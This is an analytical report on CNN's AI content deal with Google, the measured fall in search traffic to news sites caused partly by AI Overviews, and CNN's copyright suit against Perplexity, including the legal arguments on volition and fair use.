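The report concerns the pilot in general and does not establish CNN's terms. Google's opening request may differ from what a publisher signs, and a network of CNN's size can probably negotiate more changes than a local newspaper. CNN may also have settled its terms before June.

### What "enhanced" rights could add

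Both companies use wording broad enough to cover much more than the features Google has shown. FT Strategies notes that AI contracts may cover training, live retrieval, current articles or an archive "in any combination". The table separates what is known about Google's news deals from what is known about its deal with CNN. "Stated" means one of the companies has said it publicly, and "reported" means a journalist has.

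| Possible right | Google's news deals in general | CNN's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Longer extracts | Stated: Google pays for "extended display rights" | Unknown |
| AI summaries of whole articles in Google News | Stated | Unknown |
| The same summaries in the Gemini app | Reported by The Information | Unknown |
| Audio versions | Stated | Unknown |
| Delivery through a data feed | Stated: "content delivery methods like APIs" | Stated in part: Google pays for "delivery", by an unknown method |
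| Archives | Unknown | Unknown |
| Video | Unknown | Unknown |
| A promise not to opt out of AI features | Reported by Tobitt | Unknown |
| Training | Reported by The Information as a possibility | Reported by Keys; neither company has confirmed it |

The deal most likely covers summaries and audio, because the pilot exists to test them. A data feed would give Google cleaner material than its crawler can collect. CNN could send each story with the time of its last correction, the names of the people quoted and a note of which passages are for subscribers only. It could also send a withdrawal notice when a story turned out to be wrong, so that Google could remove a faulty summary sooner. Google lists "enhanced metadata and signals" among the things content partners supply to improve its AI.

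A publisher can sell access to its archive separately from its current news. According to Engadget's *Google brings real-time information from The Associated Press to Gemini*, AP, which supplies Google with current news, had signed a two-year agreement in 2023 that gave OpenAI access to part of its older content. CNN has been broadcasting since 1980, and much of what it recorded has never been on its website, so an archive clause would give Google material it could not have crawled.

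The same applies to video, CNN's most distinctive asset. Google might want clips to accompany AI answers, or footage to train a model on how real events look and sound. But the two features it has demonstrated in the pilot use text and synthetic speech, and no public information links the agreement to CNN's footage.

A promise by CNN to stay in Google's AI features would be the least visible right in the deal and perhaps one of the most useful to Google. Since August, any publisher has been able to withdraw from AI Overviews with a single setting. If large news organisations did so together, the answers to questions about current events would get worse. Tobitt's report that new Google deals forbid opting out suggests that Google is paying some publishers partly to stay in. In a separate test, Google is paying about 100 publishers for their contributions to AI search, according to Editor and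 Publisher's *Google reportedly tests payments to publishers for AI search contributions*. It is not known whether CNN is one of them.

### Does the deal allow training?

Within hours of the announcement, press reports differed on whether Google may train AI on CNN's journalism. Katz left the question open in TheWrap, while Keys wrote in TheDesk that the deal allows training and described the whole pilot as payment for "the privilege of training". Four days later, in the TheWrap column *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?*, Katz (2026) wrote that Google would pay CNN for using more of its reporting in AI products. The column's summary line, which an editor may have written, instead describes a deal "to let AI train on its content in exchange for money".

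The companies' public statements support Katz's first report. CNN did not mention training in its statement, and neither did Stein and Zaidi in the post that launched the pilot. Keys cites no document or source beyond the public statements, and appears to use "train" loosely for any use of journalism by an AI company. He also describes CNN's lawsuit against Perplexity as a dispute about training, whereas Sicurella describes it as a complaint about copying and repackaging CNN's work to power a search engine.

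That does not make Keys wrong about the contract. CNN's phrase "in connection with AI products" is broad enough to include training. So is Google's phrase, as MediaPost reports it, that the company pays for content "to develop new AI features". An engineer could develop a feature with CNN's stories in several ways:

- **Testing.** Google gives a finished model 1,000 CNN stories and checks how often its summaries drop a qualification or alter a quotation. The model's parameters stay the same, so this is not training.
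- **Fine-tuning.** Google takes an existing model and trains it further on a small, specialised set of examples, such as CNN stories paired with good summaries. The model learns mainly how to summarise news, and may pick up some facts along the way.
- **General training.** Google adds CNN's stories to the enormous body of text from which a new model first learns language and facts.

A contract could permit testing and fine-tuning while forbidding general training. When the British regulator was drawing up its rules, publishers pressed for the right to refuse fine-tuning, according to The Keyword, a technology site. They argued that Google could otherwise use their content indirectly even after they had refused its use in AI answers.

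Some evidence points against a large training licence. Google says that, in partnerships meant to improve its models, it gives priority to data in science, mathematics and learning, a list that does not include news. The promise of attribution and direct links, which Reuters reports, also fits summaries and retrieved answers better than training. The Information's report and CNN's silence point the other way. CNN stressed that it was safeguarding its intellectual property, and it could easily have shown this by ruling out training. Most likely, the contract either permits some form of training or is vague enough on the question that CNN preferred not to raise it. This is a guess, because the contract is private, and Keys's flat statement goes further than the public evidence allows.

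### What Google could keep after the contract ends

Google can stop retrieving CNN's stories as soon as a licence expires, but training is much harder to reverse. A publisher's articles influence parameters throughout the model, and so does the rest of the training data, so engineers can't remove the articles' influence by deleting a particular set of parameters.

The only sure way to remove the influence of CNN's stories from a model is to retrain it from scratch without them, which is expensive. It would be cheaper for Google to add a filter that stops the model from reproducing CNN's sentences, but the model would still contain what it had learned. Researchers are also developing "machine unlearning", which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain material. It is difficult to prove that these methods have worked, because a model that no longer gives a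 fact in reply to one question may still give it in reply to another. The stories' influence can also spread to other models, because AI companies often train new models partly on the output of older ones.

The type of licence affects CNN's bargaining position at renewal. Google would have to pay again to keep access to new stories under a retrieval licence, whereas a training licence would already have given it most of what it wanted from the archive, leaving CNN to bargain only over newer work. CNN could protect itself by limiting the licence to named models, requiring Google to delete its stored copies when the contract ends, or charging more upfront.

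Retrieval may threaten a news network's daily business more than training does, though, because an answer based on this morning's report can completely replace a visit to CNN for today's news. What a model learned from CNN's old stories does little to replace that visit.

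## How has AI search changed the traffic and income of news sites such as CNN?

Visits from Google to news sites fell steeply in 2025, and a randomised experiment shows that AI Overviews cause part of the loss. Of the ten biggest US news sites, CNN has lost the largest share of its search visits since 2024. It still earns most of its money from television, so the direct damage to its income has probably been small so far. The greater risk is to the subscription business that CNN is building to replace cable.

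### What a search visit is worth

Suppose a reader searches for the Harlan River bridge and clicks through to CNN's story. The page carries advertisements, and advertisers pay for each thousand views. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated what a typical publisher earns this way. They assumed 5.22 advertising slots per page, of which the publisher fills 75% to 90%, at $3.28 to $9.37 per thousand views. The publisher keeps 70% of the money. At the low end, a thousand page views earn:

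5.22 × 0.75 × $3.28 × 0.70 ≈ $8.99

The high end is $30.81, so a reader who looks at one page brings in between one and three cents.

One full-price annual subscription to CNN All Access brings in as much as the advertising on roughly 2,300 to 7,800 page views. The service, which combines streaming video with the website's articles, cost $6.99 a month or $69.99 a year at its launch, according to Subscription Insider's *CNN’s ‘All Access’ Launch Marks the Next Phase of Paid News Bundles*. Very few people who arrive from a search will subscribe, but CNN loses the chance to sell a subscription to anyone who doesn't visit.

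Most people probably get into the habit of using CNN before they subscribe. A reader who finds CNN through Google may sign up for a newsletter or install the app, and CNN can then reach them without Google. In Axios' *CNN CEO teases subscription product by year's end* (2024), Mark Thompson said that 17 to 20 million of CNN's roughly 170 million monthly digital users were "really engaged", so nearly nine in ten were occasional visitors whom CNN could still turn into regular readers.

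When Google's page answers a reader's question, CNN loses the chance to show an ad, offer a subscription and learn what the reader wanted to know. Some publishers now pay to get such visits back. *Is CNN in even worse shape than we thought?* (Owens, 2026) quotes an estimate that 100 leading media publishers spent $113 million on search advertising in July 2026. Owens doubts that buying visits pays off in the long run unless the visitors become subscribers or attend expensive events.

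### How far search traffic has fallen

The most widely quoted measurement comes from Chartbeat, whose software counts readers for thousands of websites. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 publishers' sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025. Visits from Google's Discover feed fell by 21%.

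November 2024 was an unusual starting point because the United States held a presidential election that month. Chartbeat also found that search visits were only 21% lower than in May 2023, which implies they were about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023. Part of the fall in 2025 was probably a return to normal after a busy year for news.

The size of the fall also depends on which sites the analyst counts. *US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover* (Tobitt, 2026) breaks down Chartbeat's figures by size of site. It also reports figures based on Google's own click counts from Define Media Group, a consultancy that manages search traffic for large American publishers. In August, *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (Tobitt, 2026) compared the 50 biggest news sites in the United States over two years. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026)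 cites a much smaller fall from a survey by Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade group.

| Sites | Period | Change in search visits |
|---|---|---|
| Chartbeat, over 100,000 page views a day | 2025 | −22% |
| Chartbeat, 10,000 to 100,000 page views a day | 2025 | −47% |
| Chartbeat, 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day | 2025 | −60% |
| Define Media Group, 64 US publishers | Since AI Overviews launched in 2024 | −42% |
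| Press Gazette, 50 biggest US news sites | July 2024 to July 2026 | −42% |
| Digital Content Next, premium publishers | Eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier | −10% (median) |

Total traffic to publishers that use Chartbeat fell by only 6% in 2025, which Chartbeat's chief executive, John Saroff, called "well within normal fluctuation". Email and messaging apps brought in more readers, and clicks from one page of a site to another made up a larger share of views. This is only partly reassuring, because readers have to reach a site before they can click around in it, and search was one of the main ways new readers got there.

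Chatbots have not replaced the traffic that publishers lost from search. Page views from ChatGPT links more than tripled in 2025, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026).

These counts show a fall but not its cause. Google changed its ranking system several times over the same period, and audiences moved towards social media and individual creators. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) also reports that news publishers lost direct visits as well as search visits after May 2024, when AI Overviews launched in the United States. AI answers on Google do not easily explain the loss of direct visits.

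The types of articles that lost readers point more towards AI as the cause. At Define's 15 leading news brands, search visits to explainers, how-to guides and product reviews fell by 40% from November 2024, while web search visits to breaking news rose by 2%. AI Overviews can replace a general explainer much more easily than a breaking news report.

### How much of the fall do AI summaries cause?

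Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), the best-known study of individual searches, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, including 68,879 Google searches. The researchers repeated each search in April to see whether an AI summary appeared. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one.

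Pew's comparison is limited because the searches that produced AI summaries differed from those that didn't. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Somebody who types "cnn" wants to visit CNN and will click. Somebody who asks how many feet are in a mile may never have meant to visit a website. Some of the gap between the 8% and 15% click rates would therefore exist without AI. PPC Land quotes a related objection from Google, that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

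In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem by assigning people to groups at random. They recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a Chrome extension in January 2026 and kept it for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest were assigned to AI Mode. In the first two groups, over 95% said they noticed no change or were unsure.

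According to revised results from June reported by PPC Land, Google produced an AI Overview for 41% of searches. On those searches, people made 0.62 clicks to outside websites when the extension hid the overview and 0.37 when it didn't, a reduction of 39.8%. The share of searches that led to no outside website rose from 54% to 73%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that produced no overview, which is consistent with the overviews causing the difference. Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page. The effect was large when people wanted information, but the researchers could not distinguish it from zero when people were looking for a particular website.

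The 39.8% applies only to searches with an overview. The effect on all searches is smaller and can be roughly estimated from the same figures. People who saw Google as usual made 0.53 clicks per search overall. Hiding the overviews would add 0.25 clicks to 41% of their searches, or about 0.10 clicks per search on average, for a total of 0.63. By this estimate, the overviews removed about 16% of all clicks.

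That is half the fall Chartbeat measured in 2025. The comparison is loose because AI Overviews had already reduced clicks before the year Chartbeat measured. The experiment also covered websites of every kind and left out phones, so the effect on news sites could be larger or smaller. Still, the comparison suggests that AI Overviews are a major cause of the decline but not the only one.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan reached a smaller estimate by studying Wikipedia. Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France that year. The researchers therefore compared about half a million English articles with the German versions of the same articles, before and after May 2024:

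- The average English article fell from 4,222 search visits a month to 3,559, which leaves 84.3% of the original figure.
- The average German article fell from 624 to 557, which leaves 89.2%.
- Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives 0.945, so English articles lost about 5.5% more than they would have lost by following the German trend.

A comparison with French articles put the loss at 4.8%. The method assumes that English and German traffic would otherwise have moved in parallel. Nobody can verify that, although the two did move closely together before May. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's visits come from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the whole loss, it would be about 13% of their visits, not far from the 16% in the experiment.

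The Wikipedia figures also show that a simple before-and-after count can overstate the effect of AI Overviews. English articles lost almost 16% of their search visits, but the drop was about two-thirds as large in German, where AI Overviews were not yet standard.

AI search may reduce clicks further as people move to more conversational products. In Agarwal and Sen's study, participants sent to AI Mode made 0.36 clicks per search, but many dropped out, so this result is less reliable. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that people went on to another website after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. A session can contain several questions, so the gap per question is probably wider. People also made fewer conventional searches after they started using ChatGPT, though their habits may have been changing anyway.

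### Google's reply

Google disputes that it sends less traffic to the web. Arun Venkataraman, who leads its research partnerships with the news industry, said at an event in London in February 2026 that search referrals "have actually not decreased based off of our internal data". According to Tobitt, he said that Google now sends visitors to a wider range of sources, and that charts like Chartbeat's cover a limited number of publishers or a particular market.

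Both claims could be true. Suppose Google sends 100 million visits a month to news sites, 60 million of them to Chartbeat's customers and 40 million to newer outlets. If the first group loses 20 million visits and the second gains 20 million, Chartbeat records a drop of one third while Google's total stays the same. An increase in searches could also hide the effect of AI Overviews. If each search leads to 16% fewer clicks, Google needs about 19% more searches to send out as many visitors as before. Agarwal and Sen found that the overviews did not make people search more, but searches may have increased for other reasons.

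There is some evidence of a shift to newer sources. Search visits to Substack, which hosts independent newsletters, almost quadrupled between July 2023 and July 2026, according to Tobitt. But Substack alone is too small to account for the losses at large sites. Her figures imply that the 50 biggest American news sites together lost roughly 600 million search visits a month in two years, while Substack received 96 million visits from all sources combined. Many other newcomers would have to grow just as fast to make up the difference. The smallest sites in Chartbeat's network also lost the most, which is hard to reconcile with a shift away from large publishers, unless the outlets that gained traffic don't use Chartbeat.

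Google could settle much of this by publishing how many searches it handles each month and how many clicks it sends to outside websites, with news sites counted separately. Figures by size and age of site would show whether newer sites gained the traffic that established publishers lost. Google does not appear to have released any of this.

Google has also argued that the remaining clicks are worth more. Its head of search products, Liz Reid, called visits from AI Overviews "higher-quality clicks". But in the experiment, people who clicked after seeing standard Google results stayed on websites about as long, and left as quickly, as people who never saw an overview.

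Even if Venkataraman is right about the total, this does not help CNN, which earns nothing from visits that Google sends to somebody else.

### CNN's lost visits

CNN's website received 48.4 million visits from unpaid search results in July 2026, down 61% from 124.4 million in July 2024, according to Tobitt. The ten biggest sites, including CNN, lost 31% of these visits combined. If CNN's visits had fallen by the same percentage, it would have had about 86 million.

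In July 2024, a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. CNN covers politics heavily, so its traffic may have risen more than its rivals' that month and had further to fall afterwards. CNN also began charging for articles later in 2024, which may have put off some visitors. No published study separates these causes from the effect of AI Overviews on CNN's traffic specifically.

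CNN's traffic was falling well before the Google deal. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) cites an estimate by the data company Similarweb that CNN's total web traffic fell by about 30% in the year to July 2025.

CNN's own figures look better because they measure people and video starts rather than visits. PPC Land (2026) reports that CNN, in its lawsuit against Perplexity, put its US digital audience at an average of 94 million people a month in 2025, the highest of any US news outlet. That figure counts each person once, however often they visit, so it can stay steady while visits fall. In April 2026, CNN (2026) reported that the number of videos people chose to start each day had risen nearly 10% in a year. People find much of this video in CNN's apps and on connected televisions, where Google Search matters less.

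### How much of CNN's income depends on search?

CNN does not publish this figure, but a rough estimate of the advertising part is possible. CNN received 76 million fewer search visits in July 2026 than in July 2024. The same loss every month would come to 912 million visits a year. If each visit had led to one page view, CNN would lose $8 million to $28 million a year in advertising revenue at the rates Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used. That is 0.5% to 1.6% of the $1.8 billion in revenue that CNN's former owner projected for 2026.

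The real figure could be higher, because some visitors read several pages and CNN may charge more than the average site. It could also be lower, because July 2024 was an unusually busy month. Either way, the loss is small for a company of CNN's size.

Hot Set's *Can Mark Thompson Finally Bring CNN Into the Streaming Era?* quotes Thompson as saying of CNN, "Almost all of its money still comes from television." Cable companies pay to carry the channel, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) describes cable subscriptions as the source of a heavy portion of CNN's profits. But Americans are cancelling cable quickly. CNN's revenue fell from about $2.2 billion in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2023, according to the AJC.

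The January 2026 filing shows how CNN's former owner expected the network to recover. TheWrap reports that the filing forecast a 4% annual decline in CNN's core revenue and $600 million in "new platform revenue" by 2030, more than a quarter of the $2.2 billion expected that year. The new revenue probably includes more than subscriptions. To raise $600 million alone, All Access would need about 8.6 million subscribers at $69.99 a year, or nearly half of the people whom Thompson called "really engaged" in 2024. He has spoken of eventually reaching millions of subscribers, without setting a date.

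In *Whatever happened to CNN's digital transformation?*, Owens (2026) describes progress as slow, writing in September that CNN "still fundamentally operates like a TV network". Losing search visits makes this transformation harder because fewer new readers, who might later subscribe, find CNN. The lost subscriptions could eventually cost CNN far more than the lost advertising.

### What the figures suggest about CNN's motive

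CNN has said it wants to reach audiences in new ways and be paid for its work. It has not said that it signed the deal because of falling search traffic. Katz mentioned that decline as context when reporting the deal, but the connection is an inference.

The deal is a reasonable one for CNN. AI Overviews reduce clicks even when they draw on other publishers' stories, so CNN could expect to keep losing visits whether it signed or not. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* summarises a survey in which 280 media leaders expected search traffic to fall a further 43% over three years. A fixed payment for several years would be attractive to a publisher facing that decline. Google's fee is secret, but even a modest one could replace the advertising income that CNN has lost.

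The fee would not replace the lost readers. Agarwal and Sen argue that licensing payments may make up for some lost advertising income but not for direct relationships with an audience, and could leave publishers financially dependent on Google. CNN may hope that Google's new features will bring some of those readers back. The features would have to bring in about 14,300 new subscribers at the full annual price to add $1 million a year.

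## Why did CNN sue Perplexity and sign with Google?

CNN sued Perplexity after talks about a paid licence failed and, by CNN's account, Perplexity kept using its journalism. Google agreed to pay, which explains much of the difference but not all of it. AI Overviews had been running in the United States for more than two years when CNN announced the Google deal, and nobody has reported that CNN threatened to sue Google in that time. CNN also has far more to lose from a legal dispute with Google.

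### The partnership that fell through

Perplexity launched in 2022. Its main product, which it calls an "answer engine", searches the web in response to a question and writes an answer with links to its sources. According to CNN's *Complaint* (2026), Perplexity had about 22 million active users in November 2025, and investors valued the company at $20 billion in its latest funding round. Perplexity also makes a web browser, Comet, and sells a subscription called Comet Plus that includes articles from news publishers.

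CNN and Perplexity agreed a term sheet for Comet Plus that took effect on 1 October 2025, and Perplexity announced the partnership the next day. The term sheet set out the main points of the deal, and the companies gave themselves sixty days to finish the full contract. Perplexity would have paid CNN, and Comet Plus subscribers would have been able to read CNN's paywalled articles.

The companies never completed the contract, and they agreed to end the term sheet on 24 November. CNN says they disagreed on "multiple issues" but names only one, the limits on how Perplexity could use CNN's content in its answers. PPC Land calls this the main obstacle, but CNN does not. Perplexity confirms in its court papers that the agreement ended but does not explain why. Neither side has disclosed the proposed price. CNN had good reason to care about the limits, because it would have earned money when Comet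 Plus subscribers opened its articles, and a detailed answer could have given them the same information without their opening one.

On 10 December, the day Google launched the News AI pilot, CNN wrote to Perplexity and demanded that it stop using CNN's content and trademarks. CNN says it never got a reply. CNN sued on 28 May 2026 in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, as case 1:26-cv-04427. The *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* had sued Perplexity in the same court in December, and one judge now has all three cases. The same law firm represents all three publishers, according to Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* (2026).

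The Perplexity suit is CNN's first copyright suit over AI and probably the first by any television network, as Stelter reports in *CNN sues Perplexity over alleged AI copyright theft*. Stelter was covering his own employer.

### What CNN alleges

CNN's central allegation is that Perplexity copied more than 17,000 CNN stories, videos, images and other works, first when it collected them and again when it answered questions. No court has yet decided whether CNN's allegations are true.

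CNN says that Perplexity uses a crawler called PerplexityBot to fill a search index of "hundreds of billions of webpages", and a second one, Perplexity-User, to fetch pages when somebody asks a question. CNN blocked PerplexityBot before and after the talks. Perplexity says in its documentation that Perplexity-User "generally ignores robots.txt rules". CNN also cites an August 2025 investigation by Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic. Cloudflare reported that when websites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity used undeclared ones that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser.

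CNN includes no records from its own servers in the complaint. It infers the hidden crawling from other people's findings and from CNN text in Perplexity's answers. Ignoring robots.txt may not be illegal in itself. In December 2025, another judge in the same court ruled in a case against OpenAI that ignoring a site's robots.txt does not break the US law on bypassing technical locks. CNN makes no claim under that law and uses the blocks mainly to show that Perplexity knew it had no permission.

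CNN gives examples of Perplexity's answers for seven articles, printing Perplexity's text beside its own with the matching words in red. One of the articles is a political analysis that only CNN subscribers can read. CNN alleges that the assistant in the Comet browser gave the whole article, word for word, to someone without a subscription.

In another CNN test, Perplexity's free answer engine declined to give an article's full text and offered a summary or a short excerpt. A paid Perplexity service for software developers returned the entire article. If the test is representative, Perplexity could withhold full articles but did so in only some of its products.

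In its trademark claims, CNN alleges that Perplexity's chatbot falsely told users that Comet Plus included CNN. It also alleges that Perplexity attributed garbled quotations from the football manager Mikel Arteta to CNN, including "I burn every of blood this football to make it better".

CNN wants damages and a permanent court order against Perplexity. US law allows a court to award up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so 17,000 works could in theory cost Perplexity $2.55 billion. But the statute counts all parts of a compilation as one work, and CNN's works fall under only nine copyright registrations. If a court treated each registration as a compilation, the maximum would be $1.35 million. CNN could instead seek its actual losses and Perplexity's profits, which would be harder to prove.

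### Facts and expression

Perplexity's chief communications officer, Jesse Dwyer, responded to the suit by saying, "You can't copyright facts." He is right about the law. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that copyright covers original expression but not facts, however much work it took to find them.

In the invented bridge story, the county engineer's warning is a fact that only CNN has reported. Suppose CNN's reporter wrote, "For two winters the cracks crept along the girders, and for two winters her warning sat in a drawer." An AI system could use this sentence in several ways.

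| Text in the AI answer | How copyright law would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| "A county engineer says she warned her superiors about the cracks two years ago." | A fact in new words, free for anyone to use |
| CNN's sentence, word for word | CNN's expression |
| "Over two winters the cracks spread along the steel while her warning lay in a drawer." | A close paraphrase that keeps CNN's image and structure, and may infringe if it continues through the article |

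A court would probably not find infringement over one copied sentence. It would ask how much of CNN's expression Perplexity's answer copied, and whether the two texts were substantially similar apart from the facts.

Michael Goodyear, a New York Law School professor quoted by PPC Land, says even short news articles usually contain enough originality for copyright. He says the important question is whether Perplexity copied whole paragraphs or only paraphrased them and took the facts. The law firm Knobbe Martens argues that Dwyer's reply misses the point because CNN presents near-verbatim copies. That criticism is fair for the seven examples, but Dwyer's reply is much stronger in the ordinary case, where a user asks what happened and gets a short answer in new words.

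Copyright protects CNN's wording much better than its reporting, so even if CNN won over copied text, Perplexity could respond by rewriting every answer more thoroughly. Readers would still learn about the engineer's warning without visiting CNN, and finding the engineer was probably the most expensive part of the story.

To build its index, however, Perplexity has to copy the page itself, including CNN's sentences, even if its answers later use only the facts, so it needs another defence. According to Bloomberg Law, Perplexity argued in an earlier case brought by Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, that copying works into a searchable database is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

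### Perplexity's attempt to narrow the case

Perplexity filed its main response to CNN, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Complaint* (2026), on 21 August 2026, asking the court to dismiss four of CNN's five counts. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considers whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Perplexity disputes the remaining count, about the index, but is not yet asking the court to dismiss it, so the case will continue even if Perplexity wins the motion completely.

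Perplexity's main argument is that it does not itself make the copies in its answers. Direct infringement requires "volitional conduct", meaning that the defendant itself caused the copying. Perplexity relies on a 2008 appeal decision about Cablevision, a cable company whose customers could record television programmes on its servers. The court held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording, because Cablevision's system carried out the command automatically. Perplexity says its users likewise make the copies by typing questions, and that no employee takes part in producing the answers.

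The comparison is imperfect because Cablevision customers received the programme they picked, while Perplexity's software picks the articles and writes the text that answers a user's question. Perplexity replies that Cablevision also decided which channels its customers could record, and still won. But offering a set of channels in advance is very different from selecting a CNN article for a particular answer.

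Perplexity also says that its answers contained CNN's protected text only when somebody asked for it. CNN's complaint gives an apparent counterexample. CNN says that Perplexity reproduced parts of its report on an evacuation around a chemical tank in California in response to a question that mentioned neither CNN nor the headline. It is hard to argue that this user chose to copy CNN's article. *Is Perplexity’s ‘no volition’ copyright strategy a clever legal shield* (2026), by the lawyer Nate Garhart, assesses the same defence in the *Times* and *Tribune* cases, and its full headline describes the strategy as perhaps both a clever shield and a long shot.

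Perplexity also objects that CNN lists nearly twenty thousand works, by Perplexity's count, but gives details for only seven. It says CNN's lawyers probably designed the questions to produce copies and that ordinary users behave differently. It had already accused the *Times* and *Tribune* of "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). CNN answers that only Perplexity has the records of users' questions and the answers they received. Knobbe Martens adds that real users have an obvious reason to seek a free copy of a paywalled article. Perplexity's logs could settle how often this happens, which is a good reason not to decide the question from seven examples.

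CNN's fallback argument is that if users made the copies, Perplexity is responsible for encouraging them and profiting from the copying. The Supreme Court made the claim about encouragement harder to prove in *Cox v. Sony* (2026). A service provider is now liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended the infringement, which means it either actively encouraged it or built a service tailored to it. CNN points to Perplexity's former slogan, "Skip the links". Perplexity says the slogan promised only to save people the work of reading many pages. That reading is plausible, and the slogan seems weak evidence that Perplexity wanted users to copy articles. It is better evidence that Perplexity meant its answers to replace visits to publishers.

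If the court accepted all these arguments, Perplexity would not be responsible for the answers, and CNN could hardly sue individual users for asking questions. CNN's copyright case would then depend entirely on the index claim.

On the trademark claims, Perplexity says it names CNN only to identify a source, which the law allows. It defends the chatbot's statement about Comet Plus as accurate because CNN had been a launch partner. The statement may be historically accurate, but someone deciding whether to subscribe would want to know that CNN was no longer included. Perplexity also says its chatbot warned that the Arteta quotations looked garbled and told the user not to blame CNN. CNN says the chatbot discussed the problem only when asked why the quotations looked wrong, and suggested bad transcription or copy-editing as the cause.

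### No ruling on the main questions yet

The court does not appear to have ruled on Perplexity's motion against CNN by early December 2026. The *Times* and *Tribune* cases are further along, but apparently also have no ruling on the same arguments. Perplexity first asked the court to dismiss parts of those cases on 27 February. The newspapers amended their complaints, and Perplexity tried again on 17 April with its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motions to Dismiss* (2026).

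Perplexity has lost early rulings in other lawsuits. In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the Dow Jones case or move it to California, as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can’t Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025) reports. That decision was mostly about whether a New York court could hear the case, so it is little help in judging the strength of CNN's claims. A year later a judge let Reddit pursue claims that Perplexity and a data company, SerpApi, wrongly obtained Reddit posts from Google's search results, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026).

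A decision in another case before the same New York court could affect CNN's case sooner. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works are waiting for a fair use ruling against OpenAI in that case.

### Do the failed talks weaken a fair use defence?

Knobbe Martens thinks the failed negotiation makes CNN's case stand out and could "doom" a fair use defence. One of the four fair use factors is harm to the market for the original work. CNN can argue that this includes the market for AI licences, and that unpaid copying cost it a sale there. It can point to Perplexity's attempt to negotiate a licence as proof that the market exists. Perplexity also shares revenue with some other publishers.

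Knobbe Martens acknowledges that some courts have refused to recognise a market for AI licences. One reason is that the argument can become circular, because counting the missing fee as harm assumes that Perplexity had to pay, which is what the court has to decide. Any copyright owner could charge for any use if the law required permission, so if the missing fee always counted as harm, hardly any unlicensed use would be fair.

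The Supreme Court also gave defendants some protection in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about 2 Live Crew's rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". The group had asked for permission and been refused. The court ruled that the refusal did not count against fair use, because fair use doesn't require permission. A company might sensibly offer to pay just to avoid an expensive lawsuit, and fewer companies would do so if courts held the offer against them.

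The failed talks are much better evidence against Perplexity on the alleged copying of subscriber articles than on its index as a whole. The term sheet covered access to paywalled articles for Comet Plus subscribers. Perplexity did not concede, by seeking to pay for that access, that it needs a licence to index CNN's public pages or to report facts from them. But CNN alleges that Perplexity later reproduced a paywalled article in full for free, which is close to what it had offered to buy.

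Even if the talks and the December letter have no effect on fair use, they could also hurt Perplexity by making it difficult to claim that it thought CNN had no objection. If a court found infringement, Perplexity's knowledge of the objection could support a finding that the infringement was wilful and raise the damages.

The Google deal may also help CNN, because it can now show that one of the world's largest companies pays for AI rights to its journalism. That is stronger evidence of a market than a failed term sheet. Perplexity could reply that Google is paying for data feeds, display rights or a promise not to sue, and that none of these proves that copying into an index requires a licence. The contract is secret, so outsiders can't tell which side is right.

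### Google and Perplexity from CNN's side

Google and Perplexity use news stories in much the same way to answer questions, but they differ greatly as business partners.

| | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to CNN | A multi-year fee, amount secret | Agreed in outline in October 2025, but no final contract |
| Permission | CNN lets search engines crawl its site, and has now sold wider rights | CNN blocked its crawler and demanded that it stop |
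| Visits to CNN | Most of CNN's 48.4 million unpaid search visits in July 2026, presumably | Not public, probably very few |
| Size | More than two billion monthly users of AI Overviews by December 2025 | About 22 million active users in November 2025 |
| Lawsuit by CNN | None | Five counts |

Perplexity argues that the clickable sources in its answers send traffic to publishers and set it apart from rivals, according to IPKat (2025), a blog on intellectual property law. But PPC Land reports that Perplexity crawled 195 pages for every visit it sent to websites in July 2025, up from 54 in January. CNN also cites a TollBit study that found AI bots send 95.7% less referral traffic than ordinary Google search. TollBit has a commercial interest in that finding because it helps publishers charge AI companies, and its figure dates from late 2024 and covers AI bots in general.

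The difference in scale is too large for better data to change the conclusion. To replace the visits CNN gets from search, each of Perplexity's 22 million users would have to click through to CNN more than twice a month.

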